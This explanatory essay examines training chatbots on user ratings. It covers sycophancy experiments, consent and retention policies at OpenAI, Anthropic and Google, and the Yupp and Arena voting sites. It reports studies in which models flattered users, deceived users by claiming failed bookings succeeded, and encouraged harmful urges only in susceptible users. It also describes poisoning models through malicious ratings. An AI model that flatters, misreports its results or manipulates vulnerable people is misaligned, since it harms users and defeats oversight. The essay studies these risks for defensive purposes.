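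OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, when about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day. One reason was the difficulty of containing its harmful effects, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima. By then a judge had combined 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The suits and press reports do not show how much of any harm came from training on user feedback.

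### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

Experiments can separate the effects of sycophancy from those of other changes between two versions of a product. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an answer that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the other, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

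| Effect of sycophantic answers | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the answer's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In the live experiment, they rated its responses about half a point higher in quality on a seven-point scale. That difference would hardly matter to someone choosing a chatbot, but reinforcement learning can exploit a small, consistent advantage over many rounds.

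The imagined disputes are clearer evidence that approval was mistaken, because outside readers had judged those cases, while some people in the live experiment may have been in the right. Both experiments measured what people intended to do about the conflict, and Cheng and colleagues did not observe whether anyone apologised.

More flattery does not always earn higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions, an "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. The table shows how often three of these versions agreed with users' opinions about language research, and how often they answered factual questions correctly after a user had argued for a wrong answer.

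| Version | Agreed with users' opinions | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline. With about 50 people per version in each study, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation.

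People in these experiments seem to have disliked contradiction more than they enjoyed extra praise. Training on their ratings would therefore make it harder to produce a firmer, more accurate model, even if it did not make the baseline more flattering. But firmness did not clearly improve the emails, whose final quality was about the same for all versions. The harm from pleasing users depends on the task, and is probably greater when they are wrong about something important. A later OpenAI model in the experiments still gave in easily under pressure, at least without the instructions it would have in a finished product.

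*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for those that could distort a person's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Users gave such conversations a thumbs-up at a higher rate than usual. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, most often because Claude had validated what the user already thought.

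This evidence is valuable because real users gave the ratings outside an experiment, but it doesn't prove that the distortion caused the approval. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but fewer than 1% of those about software, and people may rate personal conversations more generously whatever the model says.

### How honest users become too certain

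Sycophancy can mislead people even when every statement is true. In an experiment from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out a hidden rule for sequences of numbers. Those who got help from an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first and third rounds. The effect was similar when the researchers told the model to confirm people's guesses.

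The study explains this with probability. If h* is the user's hypothesis, a sycophantic model draws examples from p(d | h*), the distribution that would apply if the user were right, instead of from the distribution under the true rule. Suppose a user believes that the numbers must rise by two each time, while the true rule allows any rising sequence, and the model offers 10, 12, 14. This example is no evidence for the user's rule, because the model chose it to fit that rule. But if only one in 20 sequences allowed by the true rule rises by two each time, the example is 20 times more likely under the user's rule. A user who takes it for a random example should therefore multiply the odds in favour of their own rule by 20, so even odds become 20 to 1.

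A user in this position may sincerely give the answer a thumbs-up. Better reasoning might not help, because the user reasoned correctly from a wrong assumption about where the example came from.

Warning users may help somewhat. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates perfectly rational users who know that a chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. They became convinced of something false much less often than unwarned users. But when the rate of sycophancy was between 10% and 50%, they still did so more often than users of a chatbot that was never sycophantic. Above 60% the danger declined, probably because constant agreement is easier to notice. The simulation shows that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even rational users, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

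A company could also ask users how sycophantic a chatbot is, since a general question about quality would not reveal this. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated the sycophancy of high- and low-sycophancy chatbots, and the average ratings for the two kinds were 2.3 standard deviations apart. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the high-sycophancy kind would be higher than one of the low-sycophancy kind about 95% of the time. People can apparently recognise sycophancy when asked about it, though milder flattery would be harder to spot.

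### Measuring satisfaction over a longer period

OpenAI blamed an emphasis on short-term feedback in its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. The idea is that people may enjoy flattery today and tire of it later. But HH had already done well on one slightly longer-term measure, since users in the A/B tests were more likely to come back to it daily.

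In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and felt better after using it. They also felt more understood by it, and that feeling grew over the three weeks. A company choosing a version by user satisfaction would therefore still have picked the sycophantic one after three weeks.

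The harm appeared when the researchers asked people about their social lives rather than the chatbot. Those who had used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they did not spend less time with others. The difference in satisfaction is small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory.

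In another experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, mainly because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A company that gives everyone the version that the majority prefers will therefore override the people who value disagreement.

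Longer-term measures could still be useful if they concern users' lives rather than their opinion of the product. To reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between groups, a company needs about 400 survey replies from each, which would be easy to collect for a popular chatbot. The company would have to wait weeks for the results and allow for people who do not reply. It also couldn't tell which of the chatbot's answers caused the difference, so the survey would work better as a test before release than as a reward in training.

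### Manipulation of a susceptible few

Sincere but mistaken approval can arise without the model learning anything about the person it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model can tell users apart. They used one language model to simulate users who asked for help and rated the answers, and repeatedly trained another to get better ratings. The model they trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant that had already been through safety training.

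In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as wanting to take drugs. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority preferred encouragement to act on the urge. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. It identified them from descriptions of their character, and the result held even when they were not described as gullible.

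Training can reward harmful encouragement even if only a small minority of users rate it highly. Suppose it raises ratings by one point among 2% of users and lowers them by one point among the other 98%. A model that encourages everyone would lose 0.96 points on average, so training would discourage that behavior. A model that can identify the 2% and encourages only them would gain 0.02 points on average. This gain is positive however small the group is, but real ratings are noisy, and a tiny gain may be too weak for training to find.

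The model also learned to deceive people when they could not check its work. In a second setting, a booking tool failed, and users gave the model poor ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Composer's needless questions were a far milder way of avoiding a penalty.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in standard safety data during training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it improved the model's scores on public safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

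The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking setting. The filter caught lies about successful bookings, and the assistant learned instead to talk people out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy setting, the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

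Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found nothing unusual about the manipulative models. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training. Averages can also hide serious harm. If the rate of unsafe answers rises from 10% to 60% for 2% of users and stays at 10% for the others, the overall rate rises only to 11%. Launch-blocking tests therefore need to include simulated vulnerable users, with the kind of personal detail the model would see in the product.

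Reading the model's reasoning might not expose the problem. When the team let a manipulative model think in a private scratchpad, it usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

Later events confirmed parts of this result. GPT-4o's update showed that a product trained partly on user approval can become sycophantic, but the flattery was general and easy to see. Williams and colleagues had warned that memory features could let a model tailor harmful behaviour to one person's profile, and OpenAI later found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. In the Claude study, conversations with signs of vulnerability more often had the potential to distort a person's beliefs, judgements or actions. None of this shows that a deployed model has learned to single out susceptible users for their ratings. Meta's and Cursor's published experiments mostly report averages over all users,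 so they could not rule it out.

Rewards meant to counterbalance user approval have a mixed record. OpenAI believes that its main reward had held sycophancy back until the April update weakened it. Meta's rewards for helpfulness and safety did not prevent needless goodbyes. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it did not reliably discourage answers that could distort people's beliefs or decisions. A counterbalancing reward can help only if it gives low scores to the specific fault, which a general reward for good answers may not do.

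### Ratings meant to steer the model

Some users may give ratings they don't mean. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied in *LLM Hypnosis* whether a person with an ordinary account could plant false information in a model using only prompts and ratings. Security researchers call such attacks data poisoning. The attacker cannot write the model's answers, but can ask for text that contains a false statement and rate it favorably. If the company trains on those ratings, the model may repeat the statement to others who ask about the subject.

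The team tested this mainly on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 2,000 training examples, 10% of them malicious. One set promoted an invented animal. Before training, the model chose the false description of the animal in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company looking only at such tests would not have noticed the attack.

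A small number of malicious ratings can mislead a model even when honest ratings far outnumber them. In an experiment with false financial news, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, up from 34% before poisoning. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share of the total. A likely reason is that ratings of recipes and cover letters teach the model nothing about the stock market, so they do not counteract the false claim. Ordinary ratings would protect the model better if many of them were about the same subject as the false claim.

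The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In most of these tests about the invented animal and the false news, the model answered from what it had learned before the attack. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious, it gave the false information in only 16% of answers. Insecure coding was easier to teach, and appeared in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions after training on the original mixture. The model had probably already learned to write both secure and insecure code, so the ratings only had to change which it was more likely to write.

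The experiments used small models trained directly on ratings. A large company usually also trains on other rewards, and a model that predicts user approval would first have to learn that people like the false claim. The results show a weakness in the method, but not how easily someone could alter ChatGPT or Claude.

If an attack's success depends on the number of malicious ratings, a company should limit how many ratings it accepts from each account. With a limit of five, an attacker who needs 100 ratings would have to control 20 accounts. OpenAI's old limit for InstructGPT, 200 prompts per customer, would have been too high for this purpose. Such limits make an attack harder but not impossible, because people can open more accounts or work together, as they can when rigging votes on public leaderboards.

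Filters can screen for ratings that share an unusual pattern, such as many accounts approving the same rare claim, or for prompts that dictate what the answer should contain, but they also remove some honest data. Discarding unreliable users' ratings improved Meta's BlenderBot reward model only slightly, although that filter targeted careless and hostile raters in general. Hillel and colleagues call for stronger safeguards but did not test account limits or filters against their attack, so how well either would work is unclear.

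Companies can also limit what a model learns from ratings. They can use software to check code for known security faults, and compare factual claims with reliable sources before training on them. Using ratings only to train tone and style would give attackers fewer ways to change the model's statements about the world, but the company would also lose some useful corrections from honest users.

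## Consent, default settings and human readers

A company may have training data because a user pressed a rating button, left a data-sharing setting on, turned one on, or accepted payment. These choices differ in what the user knows at the time and how hard it is to say no, though people call all of them voluntary.

Users can decline to rate an answer by ignoring the button. Those who press it know they are giving feedback, but may not know how much they are sharing. The button appears under a single answer, but OpenAI and Anthropic may collect the whole conversation. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a joke at the end of a long conversation about their divorce may also be sharing what they said about the divorce.

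Users can leave a default setting on without doing anything. In the company's records, a user who has read about the setting and agrees with it looks the same as one who has never heard of it. The number of users who have not opted out is therefore poor evidence of how many consent.

Switching a setting on is better evidence of consent than leaving a default in place, since people rarely switch one on without some idea of its purpose. On its developer platform, OpenAI receives the data organisations use to test and customise models only if the account owner turns sharing on. However, the owner makes that choice for everyone whose data passes through the account.

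Paid annotators know that they are producing training data and how much they will earn, though someone who needs the money is less free to turn the work down. People can also receive free services instead of money for their data. OpenAI has offered free tokens to developers who share data, and some websites give free access to models in exchange for votes.

### The rules for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

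ChatGPT's default settings allow training, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. New Claude users choose at sign-up whether to allow it, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists the exceptions to their choice. Gemini users give permission when the Keep activity setting is on, as Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains. The table gives the rules for personal accounts in late 2026, and its last row covers businesses.

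| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company may train on chats | By default, on free and paid personal plans | If the user allows it | While Keep activity is on |
| How to refuse | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | Turn off the model training setting, or use an incognito chat | Turn off Keep activity, or use a temporary chat |
| How long the company keeps chats | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | Up to five years with training on; a 30-day period with it off | 18 months unless the user changes this; 72 hours with Keep activity off |
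| What feedback sends when training is off | The whole conversation | The whole conversation, which Anthropic keeps for up to five years | The last 24 hours of chats, which Google keeps for up to three years after review |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default | Separate terms |

Turning off the main training setting does not opt a user out of every use of their data. OpenAI may still train on sessions in Daybreak, an access programme for sensitive work. Its coding agent, Codex, has a separate setting for data from the user's programming environment. Anthropic may train its misuse-detection models on conversations flagged by its safety software. Google can still anonymise chats and use the resulting data to improve its services, whatever settings the user chooses.

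Users who refuse training can also lose features. Gemini users who turn off Keep activity lose the connection to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, so anyone who wants Gemini to search their email has to leave on a setting that also permits training. ChatGPT users, by contrast, can turn training off and keep their chat history.

Paying for a personal plan does not change the default. OpenAI trains on both subscribers' and free users' chats unless they opt out, and Anthropic gives both groups the same setting. Businesses get more protection, probably because they have trade secrets and lawyers and can take a large contract elsewhere. Even so, Anthropic's business version of *Is my data used for model training?* warns that rating a response with a thumbs up or down shares the entire conversation. The owner of a business account can remove the rating buttons for all its members, a simple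 safeguard that consumers might also want.

A company may still keep users' conversations after they refuse to let it train on them. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days for safety work, on every platform that offers the models.

### Anthropic's change in 2025

Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic had previously trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in. Under the new policy, it could do so unless they opted out.

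In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, published on 28 August 2025, Anthropic gave two main reasons for training on users' data. It said the data would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate, with fewer false alarms, and would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning. The company also extended the retention period from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training. The new rules covered only new chats and old ones that users resumed.

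Existing users saw a pop-up and at first had until 28 September to decide. Anthropic later moved the date to 8 October, after which users had to choose before they could continue using Claude. This was better than silently changing the default, because every active user at least saw the question.

The design of Anthropic's consent pop-up favoured acceptance. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent*, it had a prominent black "Accept" button and a small training switch that was already on. A "dark pattern" is a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* explained that to refuse, users had to turn off a switch labelled "You can help improve Claude" and then press "Accept". Users therefore pressed the same button whether they agreed or refused, and anyone who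 pressed it without reading agreed to training. Two equally large buttons, one for yes and one for no, would have produced much better evidence of consent.

Anthropic's 2025 policy may have shortened the retention period for people who rated answers. An older help page, *How long do you store personal data?*, gave ten years for data that came with feedback, and the 2025 policy set five.

Users can change their minds, but only about future training. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, if someone turns training off, Anthropic stops using both their new and their stored chats in later training runs, but does not remove them from runs that have already started or from finished models. OpenAI makes a narrower promise in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, committing only not to train on new conversations after a user opts out.

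### Project Lily

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked documents and on prompts from the project. Some of the prompts contained sensitive personal information. According to the documents, contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human.

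OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before contractors see a prompt, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Contractors don't see usernames. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they do see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. Someone's town, job and rare illness can be enough to identify them without a name.

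When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page. OpenAI discloses in its current help pages that staff and outside service providers may read content to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review. However, a person who worked with the prompts told 404 Media that users probably would not imagine that people read them. Google puts a similar warning in its Gemini notice. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who have the training setting on.

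Project Lily combines users' prompts with judgements from paid contractors, as InstructGPT did on a much smaller scale. This is a sensible response to sycophancy, because the contractor is not the person being flattered and can be told to mark flattery down. Contractors still have to work out what the user wanted, and the memory summary is probably there to help them. Privacy therefore conflicts directly with label quality, because the details that help a contractor judge an answer also help identify the user.

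OpenAI still pays people to judge answers, although it has more than 900 million users who could rate them. For this part of its training, the product mainly supplies conversations.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one such basis, and it requires a clear affirmative act. Under the regulation's preamble, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent.

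A company can rely on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent. It then has to show that it needs the data for a lawful purpose and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. People can also object. Google uses this basis to train on Gemini chats, but it relies on consent for audio and for recordings of live video and screens. This is why users must switch on training for recordings, while chats come with the Keep activity setting.

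In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can sometimes justify developing AI models. One consideration is whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way, so a visible notice matters even when the law does not require consent.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related question in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. An EU agency for failing banks had passed comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte, with names replaced by codes. The court held that the agency's duty to inform people applied when it collected the data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned the privacy rules for EU bodies, which closely resemble the GDPR. Constantin concludes that OpenAI likewise had to tell users about outside recipients when it collected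 their conversations. If so, a company that removes usernames must still tell users about outside recipients, but the ruling does not settle whether a help page is sufficient notice.

In December 2024, Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, including €9 million for processing data without an adequate legal basis, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI said it would appeal, so the fine shows how one regulator read the law more than it shows a settled rule.

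In the United States, much depends on what a company told its users. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it can require a company to delete the resulting model. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition algorithms developed with its users' photos. After the Project Lily report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled them about their privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

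Children's data raise a harder problem, because a child may be unable to consent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) describes a suit that a parent filed on 13 October 2026. The parent argues that California law makes ChatGPT's terms void for anyone under 18, even if they entered a false age. The next day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the attorneys general mainly accuse the company of making misleading claims about safety, but also of using children's data without proper consent. If courts accept these allegations, a company may have to verify ages or get parents' agreement before it trains on a young person's chats.

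### Fair exchange or unpaid work

One can argue that the exchange is fair because the company pays to compute every answer, and users give up little by letting it reuse prompts they would have written anyway. Users can also refuse, and if enough of them don't, everyone may get a better model.

However, free ChatGPT users can refuse to contribute training data and still use the chatbot, while paying subscribers contribute unless they refuse, so the data are not really exchanged for free service. A fair exchange also requires both sides to know the terms, and it is doubtful that a user who has merely left a setting unchanged knows them.

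Others see this data as unpaid labour. Years before ChatGPT appeared, the technologist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl argued that companies should treat data as labour and pay for it. The comparison is close for ratings, since a user who chooses between two answers does the same task as a paid annotator. If each choice takes two seconds, it is worth about one cent at a wage of $20 an hour. But if ChatGPT users rated one message in 1,000, at the July 2025 rate of 18 billion messages a week, they would spend 10,000 hours a week on it, as much as 250 full-time workers.

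Prompts fit the description less well, because someone who asks for a recipe is trying to make dinner and would have typed the same words even if OpenAI discarded them. The stronger complaint about prompts is that users have no share in what the company makes from them. The parent's lawsuit demands an equity stake proportional to the amount of text each child contributed. It compares OpenAI to a thief who turns stolen grapes into wine and owes "the value of the wine, not the grapes". But a model also depends on a vast number of other inputs, and it would be very hard to show what one child's chats added.

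Letting a company reuse prompts seems a reasonable trade for an adult who saw a clear choice. Taking a whole conversation because someone who had refused training clicked thumbs up or down is harder to defend, unless a notice beside the button makes this clear. Neither argument applies to people mentioned in someone else's chats. If a user describes a friend's illness, the friend receives no service in return and has no setting to turn off.

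### What refusals and deletions cost the company

Refusals probably do little to reduce the total supply of training data at a large company. If 30% of ChatGPT's messages came from people who refuse training, OpenAI would still have 12.6 billion a week to choose from. But refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly. Lawyers, doctors and people with unusual illnesses have more reason than most to refuse, and much skilled work is done on business accounts, whose data isn't used for training by default. A company that wants to improve its model at such work may have to pay specialists to write the prompts.

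Filtering also involves a tradeoff between protecting privacy and keeping prompts understandable. If a filter caught 99% of sensitive details and contractors read a million conversations that each originally contained one, they would still see 10,000 of those details. A stricter filter would miss fewer but make more prompts hard to understand, since a question about a drug dose makes little sense without the patient's age and illness. Outsiders can't check how well companies handle this tradeoff. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News for *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that there is "very little transparency" about how companies clean the data.

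Protecting users' identities can make deletion impossible. Google disconnects chats from accounts before outside reviewers see them, then keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes their activity. OpenAI similarly exempts chats from deletion if it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. Once a company has separated a chat from its account, it may be unable to find the chat when the user asks for deletion. A secure index linking the two would solve this, but it would cost money and create a privacy risk. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* warns that users' rights over training data are limited and that requests can be complex to carry out.

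Retraining a large model after every deletion request would be far too expensive, so companies delete the data before the next training run. Shorter retention periods would make this easier, because there would be fewer old copies to trace. Companies might also lose less useful training data than they fear. In Meta's experiment, recent conversations were more useful for training than older ones, at least for a social chatbot. Old records are probably more useful for studying rare kinds of misuse, where a company may need years to collect enough examples.

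## Free model access in exchange for votes

Some websites exist mainly to collect people's preferences between AI models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. Access is free, and the site earns money by selling what it learns from the votes. Because these businesses have to put a price on users' preferences, they are the nearest thing to a market test of what those preferences are worth. OpenAI doesn't have to set such a price, since it sells access to its models. Yupp, one of the voting sites, closed after less than a year, while Arena, another, reached a valuation of $3.1 billion.

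### Yupp

Yupp opened to the public in June 2025 with $33 million from investors. SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025) reported that it offered more than 500 models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Users spent credits on prompts and earned more by saying which answer they preferred and why. They could exchange credits for money or cryptocurrency.

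A reviewer tried Yupp for Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*. After each round of feedback, a digital scratch card revealed a reward, usually between 0 and 250 credits. Every 1,000 credits were worth $1, so a vote usually earned at most 25 cents, minus the cost of the prompt. Yupp limited payouts to $10 a day and $50 a month. The reviewer made $6 in about half an hour but estimated the usual return at $1 to $5 an hour.

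Paying for votes can make them less useful. People paid per vote have a reason to rush, which adds random errors. Yupp promised more credits for better feedback, but preferences can't be checked against a right answer, and the reviewer found the rewards hard to predict. The reviewer also recommended coding, image generation and logic puzzles because feedback on these tended to earn more. People who follow such advice write prompts to earn credits, so their prompts are poor evidence of what they would otherwise ask.

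The main investor was a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its *Investing in Yupp* argues that preference data "expires" as newer data replace it, so a site in constant use always has fresh data to sell. Meta's experiment with fresh and old prompts supports this. The investors also expected better models to attract more people to Yupp, completing a data flywheel. That is less convincing, because people who hear that a model such as Claude has improved can use it directly.

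On 31 March 2026, Yupp's chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, announced that the company would close. It had 1.3 million users and several AI labs as paying customers. In *Paid to use AI*, a newsletter article about the failure, Nico adds that Yupp was collecting millions of preferences a month.

Gupta gave two connected reasons for Yupp's shutdown. According to Telecomlive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why*, Yupp had not achieved a strong product-market fit, meaning that too few customers wanted what it offered. He also said the industry was moving from models that answer questions to agents that use tools and carry out tasks. Infinity Compliance quotes him as saying that "the future is not just models but agentic systems". A third explanation came from the press. According to Nico, TechCrunch reported that AI labs increasingly relied on feedback from people with PhDs and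 other specialists.

Yupp probably still had money when it closed, since Gupta promised to return what was left to investors. The payments to users were also manageable. If 1% of its 1.3 million users had withdrawn the maximum every month, Yupp would have paid them $650,000 a month, on top of the cost of the models' answers.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. It gives voters free access to models but no money. Visitors see two answers without the models' names and vote for one or declare a tie.

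A simple count of wins would favour models that had faced weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as reward models do, but gives one score to each model instead of one to each answer. It reports the scores on the scale used for chess ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes that are not ties. A 17-point lead means only about 52%.

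The formula can also compare models that were never paired in a vote. If A beats B 60% of the time, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C 60% of the time, the formula multiplies the two odds to get 2.25 to 1, so A should beat C about 69% of the time. This works only if the two sets of votes concern similar prompts. If A beat B at writing poems and B beat C at fixing code, those votes are little help in comparing A with C.

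Prompts on Arena change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share written in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. It also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. A model that was good at Russian but left early would keep a score based mostly on English prompts.

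It is unclear how Arena and the developers split the cost of generating answers. Singh and colleagues note that many models were on the site free of charge, which suggests that some developers provided answers in exchange for prompts and a rating instead of money.

### Unequal access to prompts and tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined about two million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they had both an interest in the result and unusual access to data.

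A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt the model receives. Developers whose models run on another company's computers could request only 20% of the data involving those models. The team estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while the developers of 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) had together received 29.7%.

Part of this gap came from how often Arena showed each model. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons on its busiest day, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Cohere had asked Arena about such differences in November 2024. The next month Arena published a policy committing it to consistent rates, but the team still saw large differences in early 2025.

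Companies could also enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names. Between January and March 2025, the team counted 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. These counts are approximate because the team identified the owners by asking the models who had made them. Each extra version brought in more prompts. When Cohere entered three versions instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

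According to Singh and colleagues, a company could then publish only its best version's score. To measure the benefit, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was luck, but a company could have published the higher one.

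The advantage grows with the number of entries. If a company entered 27 identical copies, each with a margin of error of 21 points, the best would on average score about 21 points too high. The team's simulations suggest larger gains, but the paper gives conflicting figures: about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

Luck is only part of the benefit of testing several versions and picking the best, because the versions also differ from each other. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. A company that picks the higher-scoring version is using votes the way OpenAI uses an A/B test. Testing that version again on new votes would remove the effect of luck from its score, but not the effect of whatever appealed to voters. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score and limit each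 company to a few private entries at a time, such as three.

### Better answers or a closer fit to voters

The team then measured how training on Arena's data affects a model. They trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. The rest came from Cohere's own collection.

The team's main test was ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts that people had typed into Arena. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The team also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

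| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, although the best copy only matched Llama. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena and do not carry over to other tasks. The first claim is well supported, but the second rests mainly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. A model could get much better at explaining a tax rule or planning a holiday without scoring any higher on it.

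The experiment also does not show whether the gain came from the prompts or from something else in the Arena data. Comparisons on Arena include answers by some of the best models available, and a small model may improve by imitating them. The judge was a language model, GPT-4o, so the win rates only roughly reflect human preferences.

Some of the gain is probably useful. The InstructGPT experiments had already suggested that training tasks should resemble what people ask for, and Arena's prompts come from real people. But its users are an unusual group. Many are developers, and they like to test models with puzzles, such as how many times r appears in "strawberry". A sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A 12,000-character limit also kept out long documents, which matter a great deal in office work.

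Repeated prompts also let a company gain points without making its model more useful. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A model trained on December's prompts would already have seen some of the prompts used to rate it in January.

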